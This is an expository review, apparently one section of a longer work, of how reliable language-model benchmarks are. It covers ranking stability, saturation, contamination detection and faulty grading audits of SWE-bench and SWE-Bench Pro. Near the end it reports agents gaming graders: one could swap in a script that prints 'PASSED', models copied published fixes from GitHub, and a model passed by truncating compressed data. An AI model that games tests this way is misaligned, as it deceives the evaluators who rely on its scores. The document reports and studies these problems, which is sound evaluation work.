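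Model rankings hold up well when only the wording of the questions changes. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had a model write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, then tested 34 models on them. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 scored lower, five about the same and one higher. Still, Kendall's τ between the old and new rankings was above 0.9 on every benchmark. However, the models' average scores ranged from about chance level to 87%, and rankings are easy to preserve when models differ that much.

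Model rankings are much less consistent when the benchmark changes. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks. The average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52, so they disagreed on about a quarter of model pairs. Even benchmarks in the same subject often disagreed. The team then gave every model the same short training on each benchmark's practice questions before testing it, which raised the average τ to 0.76 and improved agreement for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

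Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models rank fairly consistently by underlying potential, and that unequal preparation had hidden this. The finding helps someone choosing a model to train further, but someone who wants to use a model as released still faces the conflicting rankings.

Benchmarks are more reliable for a developer comparing checkpoints, because two checkpoints from one project usually share most of their training data. This doesn't apply when the developer is choosing between data blends, because a blend with more exam-style questions prepares a model for exam-style benchmarks. Much of the Olmo team's early work consisted of comparing blends.

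Some more specialised benchmarks rank models consistently. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well models forecast the effects of changes at a company. It ranked 12 models, and in 89% of pairs the higher-ranked model was also better at forecasting the effects of real changes. The figure for the Chatbot Arena ranking was 60%, though the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance and it left out one model. The models' scores on the real changes were also so close that chance could plausibly explain the differences. *SHELF* (2026) compared rankings of 24 embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. A benchmark of synthetic text ranked them in much the same order as two benchmarks of natural text did.

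Combining many benchmarks into one ranking creates another problem, because adding weak models can change the order of the strong ones. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on three tasks. Model A comes first on two tasks and second on the third, while model B comes second on the first two and first on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. If two weak models are added that beat A, but not B, on the third task, A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, for an average of 2. B then takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt warns that multi-task benchmarks become more sensitive to irrelevant changes like this as their tasks become more diverse.

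### Saturation

Rankings are least reliable among the best models, which are the ones people most want to compare. In September 2024, the scores of the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, spanned 19.2 points. By September 2026, the top ten spanned only 3.6 points, and Dong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two of them.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone can expect. They call it stagnated if the top models are tied well below that ceiling. To measure how tightly the top models cluster, they divide the gap between the first and fifth scores by its standard error, call the result R, and calculate an index, exp(−R²). An index near 1 means the gap is small relative to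 its standard error. Of the 60 benchmarks they studied, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which they count as high saturation.

The finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on one choice. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions in the standard error with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results. If a benchmark has 500 questions, and the first model scores 95% and the fifth 93%, their formula treats it as having about 22 questions and gives an index of 0.92, or very high saturation. With all 500 questions, the index is 0.17, which they would class as low. When they used the full number of questions for every benchmark, only 18% stayed in the same category, though the order of the benchmarks changed little.

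Saturation can be good news, because if every leading model passes a valid test of a clearly defined skill, the models may have mastered that skill. For example, researchers regard MNIST, an early image benchmark on which models now reach about 99.87%, as solved.

In other cases, the scoring method hides real differences between models. ALE-Bench contains 40 programming contests, and its usual scores separate the top ten models into three statistically distinct groups. Dong and colleagues re-scored the same runs as pass or fail, using the median human contestant's score as the pass mark. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and the top ten became a single group. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's score separated the newest models a little better, but 89% of the earlier models passed none of the contests. Giving more credit for better solutions restored the three groups.

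Graded scoring works only when a task has a quantity to measure, such as speed. Dong and colleagues found such a quantity in 18 of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks and in none of the 30 they sampled from SWE-bench Verified. Graded scoring also did not help separate the top models on MLE-bench, a set of data-science competitions where pass/fail scoring already separated them.

### Epoch AI's replies to pessimists

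In their conversation for Epoch AI, Burnham and Adamczewski answer several arguments that benchmarks are doomed. Burnham thinks a benchmark can be useful even if models score 100% on the day it comes out, because the result replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite fact about what models can do. This is a good defence of benchmarks as a record of ability, but a benchmark can't help developers choose between two checkpoints that both score 100% on it.

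Good design can also delay saturation. GPQA had experts check one another's questions and made sure that specialists in other sciences found them hard. Burnham estimates that the benchmark remained unsaturated from late 2023 to the winter of 2025, even though models that reason at length arrived in between.

Burnham also thinks critics expect too much from a score. A high score on GPQA is evidence that a model can answer self-contained graduate-level science questions. It doesn't show how much the model will help a working scientist, because the benchmark doesn't test that. Benchmark builders should therefore choose tasks that matter in themselves. Adamczewski accepts the principle but notes that it is hard to say which tasks count as similar to those tested, and that people will always want to generalise further.

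The host objects that a hard benchmark can cost millions of dollars and be saturated within a year or two. Adamczewski replies that knowing what AI can do becomes more valuable as AI becomes more powerful, so people will be willing to pay more for it, and a team with the only unsaturated benchmark would have something extremely valuable. Burnham suggests judging the cost as a share of AI companies' revenue. Lack of time is a harder problem than lack of money, since models may improve faster than people can write tests. Burnham recommends releasing a small sample of tasks first. Both think AI already speeds up some of the work, and Adamczewski guesses that it does so by a factor of two.

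Spending more money on a benchmark will not determine which tasks are worth including. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, observes that it is much clearer to developers how to raise scores than how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

### The benchmark-reality gap

Burnham and Adamczewski disagree about the "benchmark-reality gap", the idea that models do well on benchmarks without being correspondingly useful. Adamczewski says that in 2020 he would have expected a model scoring 50% on GPQA to have a much larger effect on the economy than such models had. He concedes that he was naive, but he sees a pattern in which people design a benchmark to capture some broad ability, models do very well on it, and the practical effects fall short. He suspects that long, complicated real-world work is inherently hard to turn into a test.

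Burnham puts more of the blame on readers. GDPval's name, for example, suggests economic output, but its tasks come with the necessary documents and clear instructions, unlike the work in most jobs. He expects a model that does well on it to change how office workers spend their day without replacing them, much as coding agents have done for programmers. He also thinks the practical effects have been large, and cites the growth in AI companies' revenue and investment.

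Adamczewski and Burnham even disagree about Winograd schemas, an older test in which a model must work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Adamczewski thinks that if AI had stopped improving once it mastered them, it would have had little effect on the world. Burnham replies that a computer that could use language flexibly would still have been one of the most important technologies of its decade. Burnham expects the gap to narrow as evaluators move to longer and messier tasks, while Adamczewski thinks they may keep running into it even as their tests become more realistic.

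## Test questions in the training data and how much they raise scores

Contamination, the presence of exact or reworded test questions or answers in a model's training data, can also raise a benchmark score above the model's real ability. A contaminated model may recall an answer instead of working it out, so its score is a poor guide to how it will do on new questions.

### The arithmetic of a leak

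Suppose a model would answer 70% of a benchmark's questions correctly if none had leaked. If 20% of them did leak, and the model now gets 95% of those right, its score is

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 95% = 56% + 19% = 75%.

The overall score rises by the leaked share of questions times the gain on those questions, or 0.2 × 25 = 5 points. On a benchmark of 500 questions, that is more than twice the standard error, and rerunning the test would not reveal it.

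This calculation assumes that the leaked questions are as hard as the rest. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, simulated leaks of easier and harder questions and found that their difficulty matters a great deal. In the invented cases below, a fifth of the questions have leaked, the model gets 95% of those right, and it would have scored 70% overall without the leak.

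| Leaked questions | Accuracy on them without the leak | Reported score | Score with leaked questions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 70% | 75% | 70% |
| Hard | 30% | 83% | 80% |
| Easy | 95% | 70% | 64% |

A leaked question doesn't raise the score if the model would have solved it anyway. Removing such questions makes the estimate of the true score worse, because only the harder questions remain. For heavy leaks, Wei and colleagues usually came closest to the true score by keeping the leaked questions and replacing the model's results on them with an estimate of how it would have done without the leak.

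### How test questions reach a model

Developers collect most of their pretraining text by crawling the web, where benchmark authors publish their questions for others to use. *The benchmark leak* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, lists code repositories, papers, and notebooks that reproduce published results among the places where copies accumulate. People also quote questions in blog posts and forum answers when discussing a model's mistakes. Some benchmark authors put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in their files so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data. According to the post, most filters don't look for these strings, and someone who quotes a single question is unlikely to copy the string with it.

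Duplicates with different wording are harder to find, and many were written independently of the benchmark. For example, MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python problems, includes the task of flattening a nested list. This is a standard exercise, so the web contains many solutions with different wording and code. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such duplicates in a random 1% of Olmo 3's public pretraining data and all of its public post-training data. A program found the training examples most similar to each test question, and a model judge decided whether learning to solve the example would be enough to solve the question.

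They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems in a test set from Codeforces, a programming contest site. They checked up to 500 candidates per problem, so even a low rate of false matches could have raised these shares, though a second, stronger judge rechecked the matches. But they searched only 1% of the pretraining data, which could have lowered the shares.

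Developers also train on synthetic data, which is text written by models. Spiesberger and colleagues note that developers now often have models rephrase large amounts of existing text, which can turn one leaked question into many variants. Translation also produces variants, and a filter that compares strings won't match a French copy to an English original.

Test questions can also enter the training data during post-training, because developers collect many tasks whose answers a program can check, and benchmarks consist of such tasks. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in the data for the last stage of Olmo 3's post-training. The Olmo team reports ZebraLogic scores for its models and has since fixed the error.

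A model with a search tool can also look up a question during the test and find the published answer. This raises the score in the same way as contamination, though it isn't strictly contamination because the answer was never in the training data. Filtering the training data doesn't prevent it.

Test questions can end up in training data without any intention to cheat. The Olmo team ran a filter to remove them, yet the copies got through. Spiesberger and colleagues could find the copies only because the team had published its data. They think that the contamination was accidental and that Olmo is not unusual, though they regard both as probable rather than certain. A developer seeking publicity could also add test questions deliberately, and outsiders who see only the score could not distinguish this from accidental contamination.

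### Methods of detection

The oldest way to find test questions in the training data is to search for text that the two share. OpenAI searched for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. This method requires access to the training data, which outsiders seldom have, and it finds only copies that are nearly word for word. Spiesberger and colleagues applied published filters to the reworded duplicates they had found, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

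Even with full access to the training data, researchers disagree about how much overlap with test questions should count as contamination. A short match may be a common phrase, and a long one may be a Wikipedia passage that the benchmark's authors also used. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) proposes judging each definition by whether models do better on the questions it marks as contaminated.

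Likelihood tests look for leaked questions without access to the training data. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, and these probabilities tend to be higher for text it has trained on. The simplest test averages their logarithms over the whole question. A variant called Min-K% averages them over only the least probable tokens, since unfamiliar text usually contains a few surprising words. Both tests work only if the investigator can see the probabilities and has questions of similar difficulty that the model hasn't seen. Without that comparison, a plainly worded question could look like a leaked one.

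Researchers often measure the accuracy of these tests by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen leaked question gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. Wei and colleagues ran the tests on an eight-billion-parameter model whose developers had deliberately inserted benchmark questions into its training data. For MMLU questions, Min-K% was barely better than guessing when the training data contained one copy of a question, with an AUROC of 0.55. The AUROC rose to 0.77 for 16 copies and 1.00 for 64 or more.

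Wei and colleagues suggest that developers "spike" their own training data by inserting a few test questions a known number of times, so they can learn what a given detection score means for their model. About ten inserted questions were enough to calibrate the simpler detection tests, but outsiders can't use this method without the developer's help.

A third method uses the order of the questions. Benchmark files usually list their questions in an arbitrary order, and a model trained on the file may give that order a higher probability than others. An investigator can compare the published order with, say, 99 random shuffles. If the model wasn't trained on the file, the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of being the most probable, so the test's false alarm rate is 1%. The test works only if the published order was arbitrary and the training data kept the questions together in that order,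 so it can't detect questions that leaked one at a time through forum posts.

An investigator can also give the model the first half of a question and see whether it produces the rest word for word. Some models have recited the published fixes for SWE-bench tasks when prompted similarly. A long exact match is strong evidence that the text was in the training data, but a failure to recite proves little, because a model can benefit from text it can't reproduce.

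Newer methods look for other signs of memorisation. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) put other examples from the same dataset in the prompt. These usually make a model more confident if the dataset is new to it, but may make it less confident if it trained on the dataset, because they disrupt the memorised pattern. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) sampled many answers to each question from a contaminated model. The answers to leaked questions were nearly identical, while those to other questions varied. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) consider other methods easy to evade and unable to measure how much a leak raised the score, so in *ConStat* they compare a model's performance on the suspect benchmark with its performance elsewhere.

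### Why rewording and reinforcement learning defeat detection

Most of these methods depend on the original wording. If a model has trained on a paraphrase of a test question, searching the training data for matching text won't find it, and the model may not recite the original question or give it an unusually high probability. Paraphrases scattered through the training data also don't follow the benchmark's published order, which order-based tests rely on.

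Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers, can hide even exact copies of test questions in the training data. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) first trained a seven-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to ordinary problems. The training data for a contaminated version also included solutions to half of the questions in six mathematics and science benchmarks. This version averaged 47.2% on the benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 38.4%. Several likelihood tests detected the leak with an AUROC of about 0.73, and a test that also used a second model for comparison reached 0.89.

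They then gave both versions a short course of reinforcement learning on clean problems. This weakened the signal that most of the detection methods relied on, and longer training weakened it further. The contaminated version still scored 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for the clean one, and kept more than half of its earlier advantage.

Reinforcement learning made the model generally more confident in its answers, which narrowed the gap in probability between leaked and unseen questions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the limit that common reinforcement learning methods place on how far a single update can change the probability of an answer. The leak remained detectable after training with a simpler method that lacks this limit, and adding the limit to that method made the leak harder to detect.

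They also trained advanced reasoning models on worked solutions to benchmark questions as the last step of training. Nearly all the detection methods then did little better than guessing, because the models had also become more confident on unseen questions from the same benchmarks, so there was little difference to detect. A clean result from these tests is therefore weak evidence that a modern reasoning model is uncontaminated.

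### Dose and model size

Researchers who add test questions to the training data themselves don't have to detect a leak and can measure its effect directly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch. They added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems for which a model must write out a solution. Up to ten copies had little effect on accuracy. Accuracy rose sharply at around 100 copies, which is about 2% of the largest model's training text, and the models trained on the most copies solved nearly every problem. The same number of copies raised accuracy more in larger models.

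Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the correct solution. They fitted the formula

L = E + C₀ · C^(−α),

where C is the amount of computing used in training and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing. For clean training data, E was 3.59. With a single copy of the test set, almost all the models achieved a loss below that floor. They conclude that one copy can be worth more than an infinite amount of clean training. This sounds more dramatic than it is, since the floor is an extrapolation from five small models and the loss with up to ten copies stayed close to that of the clean models.

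Schaeffer and colleagues found that models were worse at reproducing memorised solutions when made to choose their words more randomly. The accuracy of some heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of 40. Accuracy fell most on long solutions, because a model that departs from the memorised text at any point is likely to fail. If it has a 99.9% chance of reproducing each token correctly, it has a 90% chance of completing a solution of 100 tokens but only a 37% chance of completing one of 1,000.

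A model has much less opportunity to go wrong on a multiple-choice question. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into the training data of small models and compared the models' accuracy on those questions with their accuracy on held-out ones.

| Parameters | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
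|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Just four copies of the leaked questions raised the two larger models' accuracy on those questions by more than 15 points. If a fifth of a benchmark had leaked, the overall score would rise by about three points.

### The stage of training

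The models in that table trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which makes efficient use of a fixed computing budget. Developers now usually train for much longer, and Bordt and colleagues found that later training can erase the gain from seeing test questions. They inserted the questions early in the training of their smallest model and then continued with fresh text. After additional training equal to five times the efficient amount, even questions the model had seen 144 times gave it no advantage. In a larger test, they added four copies of benchmark questions to the training data of a half-trained model with seven billion parameters, which raised its accuracy by 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, that gain had shrunk by 87%, to about two points.

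*The Contamination Paradox* offers an explanation for why leaks can have such different effects. How much a model memorises a test set depends on its number of parameters and on how much memorising the test would reduce its loss over all the training data. When the test set is a tiny share of that data, memorising it reduces the loss very little.

This is reassuring about questions that appeared early in pretraining, but the effect of a leak in post-training has little time to fade. Olmo's training data included copies of ZebraLogic in the final stage. These were reinforcement learning tasks without worked solutions to copy, so it isn't clear how much they helped. When Wang and colleagues leaked questions only at that stage, they found no significant advantage over clean training, though their runs were short.

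Post-training can also lower a contaminated score. Schaeffer and colleagues further trained their models on MATH's official practice problems. This reduced the test-set loss for models that had been trained on the test set fewer than ten times and increased it for the others. They suggest that the heavily contaminated models learned some mathematics but forgot memorised solutions that had helped their scores more. A developer who saw only the worse result could mistake it for a decline in ability.

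### LeakScale

On an ordinary benchmark, leaked and unseen questions may differ in difficulty, and even a model that has seen none of them can solve some of both. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) removed both complications by building 2,048 families of tasks that a model could solve only by luck or prior knowledge. Half involved SQL database queries and half short Python programs. Each task came with a code and four possible values, such as thresholds for a filter. A private list with no pattern matched each code to its correct value. Singh tried all four values in each task to make sure that exactly one passed every test.

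Singh then trained two adapters for each model and kind of task. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes a model's behaviour while the original parameters stay fixed. Adapter A learned the correct values for half of the families, and adapter B learned them for the other half. For each family, Singh compared the adapter that had learned its value with the one that hadn't, using the same task. Because both adapters had the same amount and kind of training, the difference between their results measures the effect of the leak.

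Without the leaked value, the models scored about 25%, as expected from guessing among four options. The table shows how many percentage points they gained from the leak on the original tasks, on paraphrases, and on versions with renamed tables or data fields.

| Model | Kind of task | Original | Paraphrased | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQL | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
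| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

All twelve 95% intervals exclude zero. The experiment shows that a leak can raise a score even when the questions are reworded. Subtracting these figures from another benchmark's score would be a mistake, because the adapters learned arbitrary facts, each repeated 64 times, whereas a capable model can often work out the answer to a real question. If the models guessed whenever they failed to recall a value, the gains correspond to recalling it in only about 4 to 14% of tasks. Singh also used different settings for the four combinations, so the table does not fairly compare how susceptible the two models are to leaks.

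Schaeffer and colleagues found the opposite. When they reworded their questions, accuracy fell to almost zero, even for models that had seen thousands of copies of the originals. The two findings are compatible because different things had leaked. In LeakScale, rewording a question doesn't change the code or its correct value, so a model that remembers them still has the answer. The small models trained on MATH had memorised long solutions as strings of words, and they had no mathematical ability to fall back on when the opening words changed.

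### Gains on questions that never leaked

Training on some of a benchmark's questions may also raise scores on the rest. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of the 250 questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about written stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose just as much on the half that the model had never seen. Training on other text about similar topics made little difference. The gains did not carry over to another benchmark of detective stories, but the model scored so close to chance on it that a small improvement would have been hard to see.

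They then tested a more realistic proportion of duplicates. From their search of Olmo's data, they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP question. They trained three models on 10,000 examples that included duplicates of half the MuSR questions at that rate. After ten passes through the data, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the questions than models trained on examples without duplicates.

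The models may still have seen duplicates too often. The training examples included duplicates of all 125 questions at once, so duplicates made up 5% of the examples, and each model saw them ten times. For Olmo, part of the difference arose because the model trained on clean examples got worse.

Some of these gains may be real. Training on reworded MBPP problems also raised Olmo's score on HumanEval, the other set of Python problems, from 55% to 67%. A model that has learned from thousands of ordinary programs how to flatten a list has learned something useful. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge the argument that developers may reasonably try to include every common task in the training data. That may be enough for users who want help with common tasks. The gains mislead people who treat the score as evidence that the model can reason about unfamiliar problems.

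### Estimates for released models

Researchers can't add test questions to the training data of a model that a company has already released, so they can instead write a new version of a benchmark and compare the model's scores on both versions. The best-known example is GSM1k, a 2024 set of new arithmetic word problems written to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some model families did clearly worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about as well on both sets.

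As with the rebuilt ImageNet test, a lower score could mean that the new questions are harder. But harder questions should lower the scores of similar models by similar amounts, so an unusually large drop for one model family is more suspicious than a general decline. GSM1k is now mainly of historical interest, because leading models have long scored close to the maximum on such problems.

Developers have published their own estimates, based on how much the test questions overlap with their training data. Bordt and colleagues cite two of these. The Llama 3 report estimated that contamination raised scores by up to 8 points on one multiple-choice benchmark and 14 on another, while the GPT-4 report concluded that it had very little effect. Both estimates probably miss most reworded copies of the test questions.

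### Effects on rankings

Inflated scores can still put models in the right order. Tan, Li and Shen (2026) make this point in *Uncheatable Eval*, citing a 2026 study by Xiao and Cheng that found contamination rarely reorders a leaderboard. Suppose model A would score 72% without a leak and model B 70%. If both have seen the same fifth of the questions and get 95% of those right, A scores 76.6% and B 75%. The order is still correct, but the gap has shrunk from 2 points to 1.6, so it takes more questions to detect. If only B has seen the leaked questions, B leads by 3 points and the ranking is wrong.

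A leak is more likely to mislead developers comparing data blends than those comparing checkpoints, since one blend may include more pages that discuss the test. Testing the blends on very small models, as the Olmo team did, may not prevent this. The smallest models in the experiments gained least from a few copies, but the team scored its blends by the probability of the correct answer, and even a small shift in that probability could decide between two similar blends.

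## Faulty questions and faulty grading

A model that has never seen a benchmark's questions can still get the wrong score if the questions or the grading are faulty. The answer key may be wrong, or the grader may check for something that isn't in the instructions. Researchers have studied these faults most closely in SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, and in its two successors.

### How SWE-bench turns a bug report into a test

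SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. For each task, someone had reported a problem (an "issue"), and a programmer later fixed it and added tests for the fix. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must edit the code without seeing the tests.

A computer then runs two groups of tests on the edited code. Tests in one group failed before the original fix and passed after it, so they should show whether the model has solved the problem. Tests in the other group passed before and after the fix, so they show whether the model has broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

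Programmers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, often after a discussion that the model can't read. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. In the issue, a user points out that a function ignores a setting called "copy" and asks whether they have missed something. The project's programmers decided to phase out the setting, so their test requires a warning with the exact wording they had agreed on. To pass, a model would have to guess both the decision and the wording.

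OpenAI recruited 93 Python developers to look for such faults in 1,699 tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI discarded it if even one of them found a serious problem. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks, probably including some sound ones. It then worked with the SWE-bench team to release 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. The new set contained fewer long tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

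### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only six points in six months, to 80.9%. To find out why progress had slowed, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks reviewed. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and required a particular way of writing the code. In 18.8%, they were too wide and checked for features missing from the task description. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

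One task with narrow tests comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code and includes a tool for drawing diagrams of a program's structure. The issue is that the tool ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original programmer put part of the fix in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the test file begins by importing that function, but its name doesn't appear in the issue. A model could make the tool draw correct diagrams with a differently named function, or with no new function, and still fail because Python would stop with an error at the import line before any diagrams were checked.

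A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, has tests that are too broad. The original fix dealt with three issues in one function, but the task describes only one. Models often fix that issue correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI selected, which were especially likely to be faulty. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could solve those tasks from the description alone, and all the others were sound, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. The best models already scored within three points of that.

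### What the models remembered

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged nearly impossible. One came from the web framework Django, and its tests fail without a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly require. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Contamination is especially helpful on unfair tasks like this one, because a model that has memorized the original fix can also reproduce the names that the tests require.

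OpenAI then tested its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview for similar memorization. It gave another model, GPT-5, the description, tests and original fix for each task and let it question the target model over 15 turns, adapting its approach to the replies. A model judge rated how much task-specific information each reply contained. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

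All three models recalled some tasks in detail. GPT-5.2 named the method one fix had changed and gave the exact condition the programmer had added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced details of the task's description and fix, including line numbers. This is strong evidence that all three had trained on some of the material. But OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model recalled, so readers can't tell from the probe how much of any score came from memory. OpenAI stopped publishing SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

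### The SWE-Bench Pro audit

SWE-Bench Pro comes from Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI laboratories. Its 731 public tasks involve larger changes to 11 projects in several programming languages. People wrote a list of requirements for each task, which should have made the tests fairer. OpenAI's probe also found fewer and weaker signs of memorization, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited this benchmark too.

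OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and picked out 286 suspicious tasks. In one review of these tasks, AI agents ran the tests and searched each project's code to see whether a model could have worked out details missing from the instructions, and a researcher made the final decision. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each task.

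The agent review identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while the engineers identified 249, or 34.1%. When the agent review assigned a type of fault, the engineers' judgments overlapped with it in 74% of cases. The reviews differed most on tests that check too little. This was the fault engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent review assigned it to 4.1%. Both reviews may have missed faults, since they covered only the tasks the filter had picked out. They were also not fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming a first opinion.

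OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in Scale's coding benchmark were broken. It withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in a post that The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to 8 July 2026. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, had found some models copying solutions from the projects' histories. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI published the findings of its two audits without its verdicts on individual tasks. Outsiders therefore can't check the audits, and OpenAI's own models compete on these benchmarks.

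### Scale AI's reply

Scale AI responded with *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642. These changes affected two-thirds of the benchmark, but that doesn't mean two-thirds of the grades were wrong. For 223 of the repaired tasks, Scale AI changed only the files that control the grading, for example to avoid running a project's entire test suite. The table leaves out 21 tasks with miscellaneous changes.

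| Fault | Effect on scores | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions omit | Too low | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | Too low | 10 | 5 |
| Grading program or test environment is faulty | Too low | 228 | 19 |
| Instructions give away the solution | Too high | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little | Too high | 1 | 33 |

Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. If the instructions left out a behaviour that the tests checked, the engineers added it without explaining how to write the code. A different engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its fix, then tried to solve the task from the revised instructions. The team kept the revision only if this solution passed. They generally removed a task if its tests were faulty, because changing the tests to suit the instructions would have changed what the benchmark measured.

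One repaired task was to list the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, models used the folder name "Sample.app", as the instructions seemed to require, but the correct answer in the test was "Sample". No model had solved the task before the engineers added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending. All five systems they tried then solved it.

Dan and colleagues also removed some ways to cheat. The old grader ran in the agent's working environment, so an agent could replace Python with a script that printed "PASSED" and get full credit. The new version grades each solution in a clean copy and blocks internet access while the agent works. Before the block, one leading model had copied published fixes word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. Without access to GitHub, it solved only 237 of those 351.

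### Thin tests and wrong passes

Faulty grading can also make a model look better than it is. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for bad solutions that had passed a benchmark's tests. For each passing solution, an AI agent compared the code with the instructions and wrote extra tests for anything that seemed wrong or missing. It kept only the tests that the benchmark's reference solution passed. Another agent then rejected any test that required something the instructions hadn't asked for. A solution counted as wrong if it failed any remaining test.

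On SWE-bench Verified, 7.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's passing solutions were wrong by this standard, and its score fell from 80.5% to 74.4%. On SWE-Bench Pro, 29.2% were wrong, and the score fell from 51.4% to 36.4%. On DeepSWE, a newer benchmark with tests written by hand to avoid this weakness, 43.5% of several models' passing solutions were wrong. In one DeepSWE task, the official test checked that a model's compressed data was smaller than another version. The model passed by cutting off the end of the data, although the result was no longer a valid compressed file.

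These corrected scores are probably too low. Yao and colleagues did not re-examine the failed solutions, some of which may have been correct but rejected by strict tests. They also counted a solution that missed one unusual case as wrong, just like one that didn't work at all, and they relied on AI agents for the judgments.

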